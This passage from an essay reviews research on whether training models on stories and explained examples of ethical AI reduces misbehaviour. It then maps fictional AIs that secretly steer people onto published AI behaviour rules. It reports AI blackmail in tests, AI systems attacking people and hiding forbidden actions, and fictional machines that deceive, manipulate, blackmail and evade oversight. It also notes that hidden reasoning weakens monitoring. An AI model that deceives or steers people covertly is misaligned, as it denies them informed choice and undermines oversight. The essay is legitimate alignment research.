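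Training on conversations in which Claude advises somebody else about an ethical dilemma was more efficient than training on stories. Three million tokens of these conversations cut misbehaviour to about zero on a similar set of tests. Training a model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

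Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories helped. It may have been the portrayal of a healthy mind, or any story about a kind and ethical AI might have worked. This uncertainty matters for stories of hidden steering because many of the machines in them are kind.

### How long the lessons last

Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement survived reinforcement learning. However, the models they tested had been trained on documents about the constitution, so the result does not show how long the effect of the stories alone would last.

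Other experiments have had less success. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples, the second on 230,000 bad examples and the third on neither, then taught all three to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences between them. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models had to carry out tasks, their behavior did not differ significantly on average.

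Oddly, the bad examples helped in conversation. OpenAI suggests that exposure to any text about the subject may make a model more alert to it, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. But the good examples worked better than the bad ones in a blackmail test much like Anthropic's.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used about 3,000 documents to teach a small model compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

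Differences in later training may explain why these results differ. The lessons lasted in the two studies whose later training also encouraged good behaviour, and faded where it taught something else. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, but the pattern suggests that later training has to reinforce what a model learns from good examples if it is to last.

Even then, a model may behave well only in situations like those in its training. Lindsey (2026), who leads the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside its models, judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this nearly seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems,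 and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to all its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods were evidently not enough to prevent this.

Kutasov and colleagues partly agree with Lindsey. They found that training a model directly on cases like the blackmail test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour on a wider set of tests. They also claim that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour carries over further. Their experiments support this for the tests they used, but Lindsey's judgement is a reason to doubt that a model trained on stories of good behaviour will behave well everywhere.

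### Whether models inherit plots

*The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader claim, about the shape of stories more than their morals. It argues that models absorb roles such as hero, villain and underdog, and plots that build tension and then resolve it, and that long conversations drift towards these patterns. A model might then complicate a user's plan because stories usually have complications in the middle.

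The paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiments. The closest support it cites is a study in which models were given a long series of examples of forbidden behaviour and became steadily more likely to copy it. This shows that models pick up patterns within a conversation, but those patterns came from the examples in the conversation, not from novels in the models' training data.

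Another study that Rigby and colleagues cite seems to count against their view. It found that models play villains badly, making cunning characters merely aggressive. If models had learned villainy from fiction, they should be good at playing villains. Rigby and colleagues answer that kindly characters are more common in human writing. The researchers who ran the study mostly blamed safety training.

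Rigby and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed isolates the effect of storytelling. They suggest training one model on texts with classic plots and another on equally long texts without them, then comparing the two on unrelated tasks. Until someone runs this experiment, their claim is a reasonable hypothesis with little direct evidence.

### The kindly manipulator as an example

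No published study seems to have tested stories of hidden steering separately. Tice and colleagues' questions cover deception and the pursuit of power, but their results do not show what a model learns from stories about a machine that deceives people for their own good.

An AI that secretly helps people is hard to classify. A developer collecting stories in which AI behaves well could include "Cat Pictures Please" for its results, since two of the three people its AI tries to help end up happier. But the AI's methods are a reason to leave the story out, because it acts in secret and nearly exposes a man's private life. A filter that looked for hostile machines would let the story through despite those methods.

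The finding that explanations teach better than bare examples makes this harder, because stories of hidden steering have to explain why the machine acted as it did. Giskard agonises over the Zeroth Law before he lets Earth die, and Susan Calvin explains that the Machines stay silent to spare people's feelings. A model might learn from ELOPe that an AI deceives people to protect itself, which any developer would notice and try to correct, but it might learn from Kritzer's narrator that a thoughtful AI deceives people because it cares about them.

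It might also learn the opposite. Many of Tice and colleagues' good examples describe an AI that considers doing wrong and decides against it. "The Watcher Within", one of the documents that OpenAI reproduces, outlines a story about an AI that monitors another AI's code, has to choose between deception and truth, and chooses to be open. The machines in hidden-steering stories rarely make that choice, because the plots depend on secrecy. The effects of stories that condemn the machine, such as the third season of *Westworld*, are no easier to predict, since bad examples sometimes left models better behaved.

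An experiment could test whether models learn more from how a story turns out or from how its machine behaves. Researchers would write each story in four versions, in which the machine helps openly or secretly and things turn out well or badly. They would train several copies of a model on each version, then ask every copy about situations in which secret help looks like the best way to do good. If models learn mainly from outcomes, copies trained on stories where secret help ends well should choose secrecy more often than copies trained on stories where it ends badly. If they learn mainly from the machine's example, both groups should choose secrecy more often than copies trained on stories about open help.

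### Where the fictional machines would break the rules

Developers don't have to leave the choice between results and methods to a model's reading. In the version of Claude's constitution that it published in January 2026, Anthropic rules out much of what these machines do:

- **Manipulation.** Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning.
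- **Disclosure.** If Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", then "something has likely gone wrong".
- **Human oversight.** For now, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct AI or shut it down, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude.
- **Drastic action.** When Claude disagrees with what people want, it should say so or decline to take part, and not take drastic steps by itself.

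OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, has similar rules. A model must never steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, and Asimov's Machines and Kritzer's search engine use much the same methods. The Spec also forbids models to adopt goals such as preserving themselves or enforcing morality.

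Most of the fictional machines do something acceptable before they break these rules.

| Machine | Acceptable step | First clear breach | Main rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Machines | Plan production, as people asked | Withhold a warning in order to end a man's career | Disclosure |
| Giskard | Discuss with Daneel what humanity needs | Adjust a person's feelings without asking | Manipulation |
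| The drone Mawhrin-Skel | Talk to Gurgeh about his boredom | Tempt him to cheat, then blackmail him | Manipulation |
| Sterling's network | Ask a member to buy a stranger coffee | Have members disable a bodyguard without knowing it | Disclosure |
| ELOPe | Suggest wording that the writer can see | Change a message without telling the writer | Disclosure |
| Kritzer's AI | Answer what users ask | Choose what they see to push them towards a better life | Manipulation |
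| The Machine in *Person of Interest* | Give Finch a number | Hire people to preserve memories that Finch had it delete | Human oversight |
| Samaritan | Report a threat to its operators | Lead Claire into stealing files for an unknown employer | Manipulation |

Tegmark's protector god would break the rule on disclosure merely by hiding its existence.

Anthropic anticipates a defence of the kindest machines in these stories, that people would approve of their actions if they knew what the machines know. People don't have the AI's evidence, so Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI they can "rightly trust" on the evidence they do have. The company admits that this has a drawback, because Claude should hold back even when acting alone would do good. An AI that followed Anthropic's constitution would have to accept outcomes like the one in "Death Benefit", where Finch's team spares a congressman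 and Samaritan goes online.

Omissions are harder to judge than lies. Anthropic wants Claude to share useful information by default, but allows it to withhold information for a good reason, such as a client's confidentiality. A planning computer that knew a competitor's plans in confidence would be right not to warn Rama Vrasayana about them. The Machine in Asia doesn't warn him either, but if Calvin is right, it stays silent to get rid of him. He would lose his plant in both cases, and an outsider could not distinguish them without knowing each computer's reasons.

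People can sometimes check a language model's reasons by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Until people can see a model's reasons, a rule against influence for hidden reasons will be hard to enforce.
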